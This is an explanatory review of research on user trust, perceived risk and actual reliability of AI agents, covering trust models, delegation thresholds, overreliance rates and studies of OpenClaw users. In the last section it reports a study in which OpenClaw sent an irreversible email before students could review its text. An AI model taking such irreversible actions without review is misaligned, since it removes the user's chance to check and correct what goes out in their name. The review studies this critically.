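# User trust in AI agents, perceived risk and actual reliability

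## What trust, perceived risk and calibration mean

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that takes actions with tools, such as sending email, changing files, running commands or buying things. Researchers who study user trust in AI agents examine why people give a task to an agent or do it themselves, how risky they think the agent is and how that affects their choice, and whether the choice fits how well the agent actually works. Most of the concepts predate AI agents and come from organisational psychology, which studied trust between people at work, and from human factors, the study of how people operate machines such as autopilots.

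Everyday talk of "trusting" an agent mixes an attitude, a behaviour and a fact about the software. Trust is the attitude of a user who expects the agent to do what they want and stands to lose something if it does not. Reliance is the behaviour, such as accepting an output, approving an action or leaving the agent unsupervised. Reliability is how often, and how consistently, the agent does a given kind of task correctly. The three need not match. For example, a user may say in a survey that he distrusts agents but approve every action his agent proposes, and that agent may get nine tasks in ten right.

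### Agents that act

Much of the recent evidence concerns two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their own accounts, such as an email inbox. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and changes the files of a software project and runs commands there. It may show a permission prompt, a request for the user's approval, before it takes an action. Under an auto-approve setting, it acts without asking each time.

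Bad advice from a chatbot does harm only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it, and they can catch the error at any of these steps. An agent can delete the wrong folder before the user has had a chance to judge the decision. Some agent actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

Agents also carry out tasks in many steps, so their reliability on a single step differs from their reliability on a whole task. One instruction may set off twenty actions. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes all twenty without an error only about 82% of the time. A user who has watched many steps succeed can easily overestimate how reliably the agent completes the whole task.

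*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, used "agent" for a person or an automated system that actively deals with the world on someone's behalf. That definition covers today's AI agents. The review also observed that trust takes the place of supervision once direct observation becomes impractical, which is roughly the situation of someone who starts an agent on a long job and leaves it unattended.

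### From trust in colleagues to trust in machines

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something important to the truster, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Mayer and colleagues had supervisors and employees in mind. A supervisor who is willing to let an employee handle an important account trusts that employee, but takes a risk only when handing the account over, which they called risk taking in relationship.

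In their model, this willingness depends on how the truster sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so someone may trust a colleague with technical analysis but not with a call to a major customer. Benevolence is the other party's wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Experience then changes how the truster sees the other party. For example, an employee who handles an account well looks more able or more honest the next time.

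Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from behaviour that resembles it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, or because he has no alternative. Similarly, if an employer requires a programmer to use a coding agent, her daily use of it is weak evidence that she trusts it. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, his staff can predict his reaction, so they will not risk bringing him any.

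These ideas may not apply to software, because the 1995 definition covers a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. By this definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because the weather is not an identifiable party. An AI agent falls somewhere between an employee and the weather. Lee and See adapted the terms for automation. Ability became performance (what the automation does, including its record), integrity became process (whether its way of working suits the situation and makes sense to the user), and benevolence became purpose (what its designers built it for). These terms seem better suited to AI agents, because nobody has to decide whether a program can wish them well. They also leave room for the motives of the company behind the program.

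Lee and See placed trust one step further from behaviour than Mayer and colleagues had. They adopted a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so reliance also depends on workload, the operator's confidence in their own skill, and the effort of switching the automation on. For example, an operator who trusts a system and intends to use it may not have time to do so.

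In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance. Lee and See gave examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

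False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and they often occur because designers did not account for how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent action in 200 is harmful, and that a warning appears on every harmful action and on 5% of the harmless ones. Over 1,000 actions, the user sees 5 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. A user who learns from this to dismiss the warnings is being reasonable, but will also dismiss the 5 correct ones.

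Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation. An error of omission is missing a critical event because the system did not flag it. With an agent, commission would be approving a deletion even though the list on the screen includes a folder the user needs. Omission would be failing to notice that an invoice never went out because the agent reported no problem.

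*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a paper on AI agents in time-pressured decisions, treats inappropriate reliance as a form of automation bias. It is safer to distinguish the two, because overreliance is a countable behavior, accepting or approving what the agent gets wrong, and automation bias is only one possible cause of it. For example, a user who approves a wrong action with no evidence against it, and no way to get any, has overrelied without being biased.

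Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's real capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and distrust, in their usage, is trust that falls short of it. They added two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when capability changes. If an agent succeeds at 50% of one kind of task and 95% of another, and a user's trust only goes from 70 to 75 out of 100 between them, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. A user with high functional specificity trusts an agent to sort mail but not to delete it. A user with high temporal specificity trusts an agent less when conditions change in a way that makes it perform worse.

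The last of the founding works, Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of 127 experiments with automated systems, sorted the influences on a person's trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is the person's general tendency to trust, situational trust depends on the setting and the person's state at the time, and learned trust comes from experience with the system or from what the person has heard about it. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, considered this the most detailed framework for asking whether trust differs between kinds of technology.

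People with a trusting disposition do not necessarily overrely on automation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others, when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Lee and See suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. One surprising result from one condition is weak support for that hypothesis, but it does show that a general liking for automation is not proof of careless use.

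### Three claims about risk

Mayer and colleagues complained that earlier writers had not made clear whether risk comes before trust, is the same as trust, or results from it. The confusion persists because three different claims about risk and trust all sound like common sense.

The concept of trust presupposes risk, since nobody needs to trust anybody when nothing is at stake. For example, a user hardly needs to trust an agent that can only rearrange a copy of some holiday photographs. When the risk is higher, a user needs more trust to rely on an agent, but this does not imply that the user will trust it more or less.

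Another claim is that perceived risk lowers trust, meaning that seeing an agent as dangerous causes people to trust it less. Pearson et al. (2016) designed an experiment to test whether two situational factors, perceived risk and workload, might shift people's trust in a human or automated source of information. The claim could hold for some risks and not others. Learning that agents sometimes delete files should lower trust in them, because it is evidence about how they behave. Learning that the files are irreplaceable is not a reason to trust the agent less, because it only shows how much a deletion would matter.

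The remaining claim is the reverse, that trust lowers perceived risk. Perceived risk is the loss a user expects from using the agent, given how likely and how bad the harm seems. If *q* is the user's estimate of the chance that the agent gets the task right, and *c* is the loss if it does not, the expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *c*. A user who trusts the agent more has a higher *q*, and so a lower expected loss. Some of the link between trust and perceived risk is therefore arithmetic, and would appear even if neither had any psychological effect on the other.

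Mayer and colleagues avoided this by defining perceived risk more narrowly, as the chances of gain and loss in the situation, excluding the truster's beliefs about the particular party. Trust and risk are then separate, and the truster weighs one against the other. This definition is hard to apply in questionnaires about AI agents, though, because people answering an item such as "using this agent is risky" are likely to think of the agent and the stakes together.

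If survey respondents who see more risk in an agent also report less trust in it, the correlation is equally consistent with perceived risk lowering trust and with low trust raising perceived risk. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to raise the stakes without changing the agent's record and see whether trust drops, then change the record without changing the stakes and see whether perceived risk changes.

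### The delegation threshold

Mayer and colleagues proposed that people take a risk on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, but they gave no common unit for comparing the two. Expected value provides one, with some simplification.

Suppose an agent completes a task correctly with probability *p*. A correct result is worth *b* to the user, an error costs *c*, and not delegating is worth nothing either way. The expected value of delegating is *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*. Delegating beats not delegating when this is above zero, that is, when *p* × (*b* + *c*) is greater than *c*, or

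*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a correct result gains the user 10, and an error loses 10. The threshold for delegating is then a success rate of 10/20, or 50%, and each delegation gains 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 on average. If an error loses 990 instead, the threshold rises to 990/1,000, or 99%, and each delegation loses 40 on average (9.5 − 49.5). The right decision is now not to delegate, even though the user's estimate of the agent is the same. A user who refuses to let an agent do a risky task therefore does not necessarily distrust it. Delegating to this agent breaks even when an error loses 19 times what a success gains, and for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the ratio is 99.

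A question like "would you let an agent pay your bills?" thus measures at least three things: what the respondent thinks of the agent, how much she values having the bills paid, and how bad a wrong payment would be. Backups, refunds and spending limits can change the answer by reducing *c*, without improving the agent.

The alternative to delegating is usually doing the job oneself, which takes effort and can also go wrong. Suppose the user would succeed with probability *s* and values the saved effort at *e*. Delegating is then better when *p* is greater than *s* − *e* / (*b* + *c*). For a careful user who gets it right 99.9% of the time at an effort worth 5, the threshold is about 75% in the low-stakes case above and 99.4% in the high-stakes one. Saved effort can therefore make up for a good deal of unreliability when errors do little harm, but for almost none when they do serious harm.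 Self-confidence, which Lee and See listed among the influences on reliance, enters the formula as the user's own estimate of *s*. A user who rates herself highly may leave an agent unused even if she doesn't have a low opinion of it.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) takes a similar approach to the choice between automated and manual control. The causes of misuse and disuse it lists include misjudging the utility of each option and not recognising that both are available. A present-day example of the second might be someone who switched on auto-approve months ago and has since forgotten about it.

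Whether a wrong estimate of reliability leads to a bad decision depends on the stakes. A user who believes that the 95% agent succeeds only 80% of the time still decides correctly when the threshold is 50% (she delegates) and when it is 99% (she refuses). Her mistake leads her to the wrong decision only when the threshold is between 80% and 95%, for instance when success gains 10 and an error loses 90, so a badly calibrated user can go a long time without making a bad decision.

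The calculation leaves out a lot. It treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to frequent minor losses, which few sensible people do, and it assumes that users can estimate *c* in advance. A user who is averse to large losses will demand more than the threshold, but again this doesn't mean she doubts the agent.

### Counting errors of reliance

A two-by-two table can show whether an agent's work was right or wrong and whether the user accepted or rejected it. The figures below are invented and cover 100 proposed actions.

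| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| User rejects | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong actions that the user accepts (12 out of 20, or 60%). The underreliance rate is the share of right actions that the user rejects (8 out of 80, or 10%). The rates have different denominators, so one can be high while the other is low, and lowering one may raise the other. A user who rejects everything has an overreliance rate of zero. A user who turns on auto-approve and never checks afterwards has an underreliance rate of zero and an overreliance rate of 100%.

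The overall acceptance rate is often the easiest number to get from usage records, but it doesn't show the difference. The user in the table accepts 84% of actions. A sharper user could have the same acceptance rate by accepting all 80 right actions and only 4 of the wrong ones, with an overreliance rate of 20%. Someone who accepted 84% of actions at random, without looking, would have an overreliance rate of about 84%.

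The rates also do not reflect how serious each mistake is. If every wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected action counts as a loss of 10, the mistakes in the table add up to 200. If each wrongly accepted action counts as a loss of 990 instead, the total is 11,960, and nearly all of it comes from the twelve wrongly accepted actions.

An average trust score has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent gets 95% of calendar entries and 65% of travel bookings right, and does equal numbers of each, so it is right 80% of the time overall. Anna rates her trust at 95 for calendar entries and 65 for bookings, Ben rates his at 80 for both, and Carla rates hers at 65 for calendar entries and 95 for bookings. All three average 80, so a study that recorded only the average would count them all as well calibrated, but only Anna is. Ben is 15 points out on each kind of task. Carla is 30 points out on each and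 trusts the agent more on the task it does worse, so she will check the calendar entries and let the bookings through. Averaging across users can hide errors in the same way. If half the users say 100 and half say 60, the group average matches the agent's overall reliability even though every user is 20 points out.

Even Anna's kind of calibration may not prevent errors. Matching her trust to the agent's average reliability is a lesser skill than catching its mistakes. Suppose she knows that 65% of bookings come out right but cannot spot the faulty ones. She can accept them all or reject them all. If errors do little harm, she should accept them all, and her overreliance rate on bookings will be 100% even though her trust is exactly right. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, expect neither misuse nor disuse when trust is calibrated, meaning that it corresponds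 exactly to a system's capabilities and performance. That expectation is too hopeful when users cannot tell good actions from bad ones. Some researchers also dispute whether calibration is the proper goal.

Ventura and colleagues designed their experiment around this objection to global trust ratings. They recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge 15 outputs each from a system that classifies skin lesions. They paid a bonus for accurate estimates of prediction quality, so that no one earned more by reporting high or low trust. Participants rated each case and the system as a whole, and the researchers compared both kinds of rating with the system's performance on the cases each person saw. Calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases, but the researchers did not show participants the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes. Users of AI agents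 often lack this feedback too, because an action may leave no visible trace or its consequences may arrive weeks later.

The participants also had trouble telling apart their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, which they were asked about separately for every case. The system only gave advice, and the participants were not its regular users, so the result may not apply to agents. But it is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires, because a respondent who ticks "I trust it" may be reporting an attitude or guessing how often the system is right.

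## How perceived risk turns into distrust: a survey of OpenClaw users

A March 2026 preprint reports a survey of 436 people who had used the AI agent OpenClaw, examining how they connect risk with trust. OpenClaw was first released in November 2025 under another name, so no respondent had known it for more than a few months.

### From worry to intention

The survey followed a framework in which people's thoughts about a product shape their feelings about it, and their feelings shape what they intend to do. This is similar to the chain from beliefs to behaviour that Lee and See adopted, but it stops one step earlier, at intention. The thoughts included three attractions of OpenClaw: how personal it seemed, how intelligent it seemed, and how much better it was than existing tools (its "relative advantage"). They also included worries about privacy, risk and opacity (the difficulty of understanding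 how the system reaches its decisions). The feelings were a favourable opinion of the agent ("attitude") and distrust.

Perceived risk meant the belief that using OpenClaw could end badly, for example through errors, unintended actions or security holes. Distrust meant unease about the agent and doubt that it was reliable or safe. Respondents answered three questions on each.

Structural equation modelling treats each thought or feeling as a hidden quantity and infers it from people's answers to several questions. The researcher draws arrows between these quantities in advance, and the method estimates how strong each link is. A coefficient of 0.28 on an arrow means that people who are one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) higher on the first quantity are on average 0.28 standard deviations higher on the second, if they are equal on the other quantities with arrows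 to the second.

| Thought about OpenClaw | Feeling | Thought to feeling | Feeling to intention | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Distrust | 0.28 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Privacy concern | Distrust | 0.24 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Opacity | Distrust | 0.19 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Relative advantage | Attitude | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Perceived intelligence | Attitude | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Perceived personalisation | Attitude | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

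The last column multiplies the two steps. Someone who is one standard deviation above average in perceived risk, and average in the other five thoughts, should be 0.06 standard deviations below average in intention to use OpenClaw, or at roughly the 48th percentile instead of the 50th. The same increase in relative advantage would move a person up to the 56th. If each of the three worries rises by one standard deviation, intention falls by about 0.16 standard deviations (0.71 × 0.22), as much as the same increase in relative advantage raises it.

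On these figures, people's intentions were much more strongly related to how useful they found OpenClaw than to how worried they were. The order of the three worries is less certain. Their coefficients have margins of error of about ±0.14 to ±0.16, so the survey cannot show that perceived risk produces more distrust than concerns about privacy or opacity do.

The −0.06 may understate how much perceived risk matters. It covers only the effect that is unique to perceived risk and passes through distrust. The plain correlation between perceived risk and intention was −0.29, nearly five times as large. Respondents who saw more risk also tended to worry about privacy and opacity, and to have a less favourable attitude to the agent (a correlation of −0.31). The model doesn't include an effect of perceived risk on attitude, so if fear of what the agent might do also worsens people's general opinion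 of it, the −0.06 leaves that out.

The published numbers are also not fully consistent. Attitude and distrust had a correlation of −0.41, so the coefficients imply a correlation between attitude and intention of about 0.58 (0.49 + 0.22 × 0.41), but the published correlation is 0.72. Ordinary regressions calculated from the published correlations give products of −0.06 for perceived risk and 0.23 for relative advantage. The contrast between the two therefore remains, but the exact size of the coefficients deserves little weight.

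### What a survey of users leaves out

The sample excludes people who never tried OpenClaw because it seemed risky, and this can distort the result. Suppose that 100 people consider installing an agent. Half think it is risky, half think it is useful, and the two opinions are unrelated, so each combination has 25 people. Everyone installs it except the 25 who find it risky and not useful. Among the 75 users, everyone who sees a risk also finds the agent useful, but only half of those who see no risk do. In a survey of these users, the worried ones would seem more enthusiastic than the rest, even though worry had kept half of the worried people from installing the agent.

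OpenClaw users did not show such an extreme pattern, since those who saw more risk rated OpenClaw's relative advantage lower (a correlation of −0.30). But this kind of selection would still weaken the link between risk and intention, so the −0.06 may understate that link for people deciding whether to install an agent.

The questions about risk and distrust also overlapped. A person who thinks OpenClaw may take unintended actions already has a reason to doubt that it is safe, so part of the link between risk and distrust may come from asking about one opinion twice. A standard check compares how closely the answers within each set of questions agree (0.87 for risk and 0.86 for distrust) with the correlation between the two sets (0.60). The agreement within each set was much higher, so respondents did not treat the two sets as interchangeable. But the check can't show whether distrust is a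 separate feeling that perceived risk produces or a more general way of stating the same judgement.

The survey measured distrust but not trust, and the two may not be simple opposites. The correlation between attitude and distrust was −0.41, so many people could have liked OpenClaw and still distrusted it.

Everyone answered the survey only once, so the data cannot show whether perceived risk or distrust came first. The arrows in the model point from risk to distrust because the framework assumes that thoughts come before feelings.

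The survey also did not record how often OpenClaw did what its users wanted. Survey researchers use "reliability" to mean how consistently people answer related questions. Without a success rate, nobody can tell whether the distrustful respondents were too suspicious or the others too trusting. If OpenClaw often failed at the tasks respondents gave it, the path from perceived risk to distrust may just reflect sound judgment.

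### Trust alongside worry in China

If seeing risk makes people distrust AI, people who trust it should generally see less risk. A much larger survey only partly supports this prediction. For *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), interviewers visited households across 31 Chinese provinces, regions and municipalities between October 2024 and February 2025 and collected 10,294 valid responses. The main analysis covers 6,617 of these people. It leaves out more than a third of the sample, who answered "do not know" to key questions and probably included many who had thought little about AI.

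The survey measured four aspects of trust in automated technology. Three of them, competence, benevolence and integrity, are close to the three qualities in the model by Mayer and colleagues. The fourth, "trusting stance", is a general readiness to engage with automated systems, whatever a person knows about any particular one. People who scored higher on any of the four also tended to see more benefits from AI. With the other aspects and knowledge of AI held constant, people with a more trusting stance saw slightly more risk (a coefficient of 0.066), while people who believed more strongly in the technology's benevolence saw less (−0.198). Competence and integrity had no clear link with perceived risk.

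The paper uses the term "vigilant trust" for openness to AI combined with alertness to its dangers. The idea is that people who are willing to engage with AI pay more attention to it and so notice more of its good and bad sides. Respondents who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it (0.055), but perceived benefits had a much stronger link with acceptance (0.300).

*Beyond Risk Reduction* offers three explanations for this. People who think hard about AI may be more likely both to notice its risks and to adopt it. Users may see serious risks but expect the benefits to outweigh them. Or they may regard risk as a normal part of innovation, in a country where AI is spreading quickly with official support. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

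Another possible explanation is that some people agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which alone would make trust, perceived benefits and perceived risks rise together. The questionnaire had one reverse-worded trust item, about wariness, that might have helped to detect this habit. It barely correlated with the other competence item (0.13), and the researchers dropped it from the competence score. They also did not measure vigilance directly, but inferred it from the pattern of answers. A habit of agreeing cannot easily explain why belief in benevolence went with lower perceived risk, and that link is about three times as strong as the link between trusting stance and higher perceived risk. The survey therefore gives better evidence that some kinds of trust go with lower perceived risk than that others go with higher perceived risk.

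American data look more conventional. *In AI We Trust* (2025) analyzed a national survey of US adults and linked trust in those who manage AI with stronger support for AI, both directly and through perceptions of risk and benefit. The strength or direction of the link between trust and support differed between liberals and conservatives, so a single figure for the whole country can mislead.

### A human-like financial adviser

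An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different versions of a system. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) did this with 1,256 people and eight versions of a simulated AI financial adviser. Each version had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. Participants asked the adviser how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. They then rated how human-like the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

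The researchers distinguished cognitive trust, the belief that the adviser is competent and credible, from affective trust, a sense of its warmth and goodwill. They concluded that human-likeness lowers perceived risk indirectly, by raising trust.

The randomised part of the experiment does not support that conclusion. The eight designs changed how human-like the adviser seemed, mainly through its writing style, but they explained only 1.6% of the variation in that impression and made no significant difference to either kind of trust. The link with trust appeared only in participants' own impressions. Those who found the adviser more human-like, whichever version they had seen, trusted it more, and those with more cognitive trust rated the advice as less risky. These are correlations, as in a survey, and someone who generally likes chatbots might answer all three questions favourably. Reani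 and colleagues say their analysis does not establish the causal order.

Overall, participants who found the adviser more human-like thought its recommendation was slightly riskier (0.084). They also tended to have more cognitive trust, which was associated with lower perceived risk, but this indirect association (0.218 × −0.320 = −0.07) was weaker than the direct association between human-likeness and higher perceived risk (0.154). Depending on the analysis, affective trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk or had no clear link with it.

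The pattern also depended on how much participants said they knew about finance. Among those who rated their knowledge low, the indirect link through cognitive trust was −0.093, and the direct link was indistinguishable from zero. Among those who rated it high, the indirect link was weaker, at −0.060, and the direct link was 0.161. (The abstract describes the indirect link for knowledgeable participants as positive, but the detailed results give this negative figure.) A human-like impression was therefore associated with somewhat lower perceived risk among novices and higher perceived risk among people who felt they knew the subject. Together, the measured factors explained only about 7% of the differences in perceived risk.

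### Which comes first

In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), a review of research on many kinds of hazard, Siegrist concluded that most studies of trust and risk perception are surveys that provide little information about causes. He called for more experiments.

A user's general opinion of an agent may also shape both her trust in it and the risk she perceives. *Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used three sets of data on British views of genetically modified food to compare whether trust in regulation makes people accept the food or accepting the food makes them trust its regulation. The second explanation could also apply to OpenClaw, where a user may call the agent safe and say she doesn't distrust it simply because she likes it. A reassuring safety notice might then lower her risk ratings without changing what she intends to do.

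There is some experimental evidence that perceived risk can change trust, but it comes from automated driving. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), about 70 participants received different risk-related information depending on whether they were in a low-risk, high-risk or control group. The low-risk group trusted the vehicle more than the control group did. This supports the causal direction in the OpenClaw survey, from perceived risk to distrust. But telling people that a car is low-risk may also suggest that it drives well, so the experiment does not show that higher stakes alone would reduce trust.

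The same experiment also compared rides with and without driving errors. Errors raised perceived risk more in the control group than in the high-risk group, which could mean that a warning reduces the effect of errors. But the interaction was far from statistically significant, so this is only a possibility for further research to test.

The financial adviser experiment could not test the reverse claim, that trust lowers perceived risk, because its designs did not alter trust.

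Another approach is to survey the same people repeatedly and test whether their perceived risk predicts their later distrust, after allowing for how distrustful they already were. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed American employees three times, using this kind of design to study forms of trust rather than perceived risk. They found that calculative trust, which rests on weighing gains and losses, led to cognitive trust, which then led to affective trust.

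In a conference talk, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Ehrhardt described a study design closer to the question about OpenClaw. He surveyed a panel of Americans six times about how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI, to see how changes in these perceptions relate to delegation. The panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434. If people put off by AI were more likely to drop out, the panel would underrepresent them, as a survey of current users does.

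The safest conclusion is that users who see more risk in OpenClaw also distrust it more. Perceived risk and distrust could plausibly increase each other. Someone who hears about a deleted inbox may trust the agent less, and then be more likely to notice later reports of failures.

### How the results could fit together

The OpenClaw survey, the Chinese survey and the financial experiment measured perceptions of different risks. OpenClaw users judged the risks of using one agent. The Chinese respondents judged the risks of AI in general, including job losses and algorithmic bias, and the experiment's participants judged the risks of an investment. A person can reasonably trust an agent with her calendar and still expect AI to put people out of work.

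Different kinds of trust were also related differently to perceived risk. Perceived risk was lower among people who thought the financial adviser competent and among those who believed that automated technology means well. It was not lower among people who were merely open to automation or who felt warmth towards the adviser. This suggests that a favourable judgement of a system reassures people more than a general liking for technology does. However, belief in competence made no clear difference to perceived risk in the main Chinese analysis. This may be because a more capable AI seems more likely to take someone's job, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

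Knowledge may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Respondents to the Chinese survey who knew more about AI saw more risk in it, and participants who said they knew more about finance saw more risk in the adviser's recommendation. OpenClaw's early users may well have known more about the technology than the average person, but the survey did not measure this.

The Chinese survey asked about AI broadly, and the adviser in the financial experiment only made a recommendation, which participants could ignore, so neither study tested an agent that acts. *From User Experience To Trust* (Dwivedi, Al-Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) studied Manus, an agent that plans and carries out tasks in many steps. An analysis of 55,667 online reviews found that satisfaction, especially its emotional side, strongly predicted trust. This is consistent with the OpenClaw survey, in which favourable attitude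 played a large part. But the study didn't measure perceived risk, and it drew its evidence for both satisfaction and trust from the same reviews, so the two may overlap.

With agents, trust and perceived risk could also rise together because people give more access to an agent they trust. Suppose a user thinks an agent has a 90% chance of handling a job properly and lets it work only on files worth 100 to her. Her expected loss is 10. After some months of good results, she raises her estimate to 98% and connects the agent to her inbox, where a mistake would mean a loss of 1,000. Her expected loss is now 20. She trusts the agent more and is also right to see twice as much risk in using it. None of the three studies recorded how much access people gave to an AI, so none could detect this.

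## Why people trust one agent with some tasks only

The survey of OpenClaw users measured how much people distrusted the agent as a whole. But a user may be happy to let an agent search her files and still want to read every email before it goes out. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) looked for such differences by having 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw and rate the agent after each one.

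All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw and few had much experience with any agent. They worked on the researchers' machine with invented documents and a test email account, so mistakes had no real consequences.

### One agent, five tasks

OpenClaw first searched a folder of mixed documents for a tuition payment deadline. It then used meeting notes and project files to draft an email asking a professor for clarification, and sent it. Next, it compared three internship offers and recommended one, then planned a two-day schedule. Finally, it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit by finding the right version and looking for missing materials.

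The researchers classified the tasks by how much private information they exposed, how serious an error would be, and whether it could be undone. The last three columns of the table give the students' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Privacy exposure | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
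| Email to professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Internship comparison | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Submission check | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students also rated how much supervision the agent needed, how useful it was, how well they understood beforehand what it would do, and how much they wanted to check the result.

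The researchers used a Friedman test to check whether the students' ratings differed between tasks. The test ranks each student's five ratings and measures whether the students' rankings agree more than chance would explain. If the tasks made no difference, agreement this strong would occur about 3 times in 1,000 for trust, and less than once in 1,000 for the wish to be asked. The students agreed much more on when the agent should ask them than on when to trust it, scoring 0.44 and 0.20 respectively on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

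Comparing tasks in pairs gave similar results. Participants wanted to be asked significantly more for the email than for any other task. Trust was significantly lower for the email than for the file search, the comparison and the submission check, but the difference between the email and the schedule was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Supervision, understanding and the wish to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks.

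Trust returned to 3.95 on the task right after the email. The students apparently did not conclude from the email that OpenClaw was untrustworthy in general, though no comparison group skipped the email.

### What was different about the email

Pochampally and colleagues argue that trust drops when an action is both irreversible and visible to other people, and that stakes alone don't explain the drop. Their main evidence is the submission check, which had the highest stakes but got ratings close to those of the low-stakes tasks.

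However, the researchers also labelled the submission check irreversible and gave it the same privacy level as the email. The two tasks' labels differ only in stakes, which should have made the submission check look worse. The explanation must therefore be something the labels don't cover.

Students' trust probably differed between the tasks because of what the agent did in each. In the submission check, OpenClaw only pointed to a file, which the student could open before submitting anything. In the email task, OpenClaw had already sent the message by the time the student could object. The study doesn't show that students are relaxed about high-stakes actions, because OpenClaw never took one. A better test would have had OpenClaw upload the assignment.

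Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email and the submission check differ in several ways, including the type of action and its social consequences. They call for a factorial experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately while holding the stakes constant.

Quality may also explain part of the drop. The email had the lowest success rating, 3.70, against 4.30 to 4.80 for the others. Among the other four tasks, success and trust were almost unrelated. The schedule scored half a point lower than the submission check on success but slightly higher on trust. This suggests that something besides quality also affected trust, but four averages are weak evidence, and a bad email may hurt trust more than a mediocre schedule does. A more direct test would be whether the students who gave the email full marks also trusted the agent less on that task. The success rating is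 also ambiguous, since a student who was annoyed that OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them may have marked it down for that.

The fixed order of the tasks is another problem. The email came second for everyone, so it was the students' first experience of OpenClaw doing something that others could see. The version of OpenClaw in the study also sent emails without showing them to the students first, and the researchers accept that this design partly explains the strong reaction.

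Each rating came from a single question, and the sample was only 20 students, all in computer science. The gap in trust between the email and the schedule totals 15 points across the group, the same as if 15 students had each given one point less. The researchers suggest that less technical people would be at least as cautious, but they cannot test that with this sample.

### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues introduced the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user thinks the agent did the work well but regrets that it acted without asking. It differs from disappointment with a bad result. In what aviation researchers call automation surprise, a pilot is confused by something the autopilot did correctly, whereas a user with delegation regret knows what the agent did.

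In their comments on the email task, all 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student thought it had done "a good job" with the information but felt that letting it send the email unchecked might be risky. Another acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

The second student's case makes it harder to say that the agent exceeded its authority. The students asked OpenClaw to draft and send an email, and it did, although they had not approved the text. This student wanted to review the email first in case there was something to add or leave out. That is a concern about content, so the regret cannot be entirely separate from quality, although the researchers' definition requires it to be.

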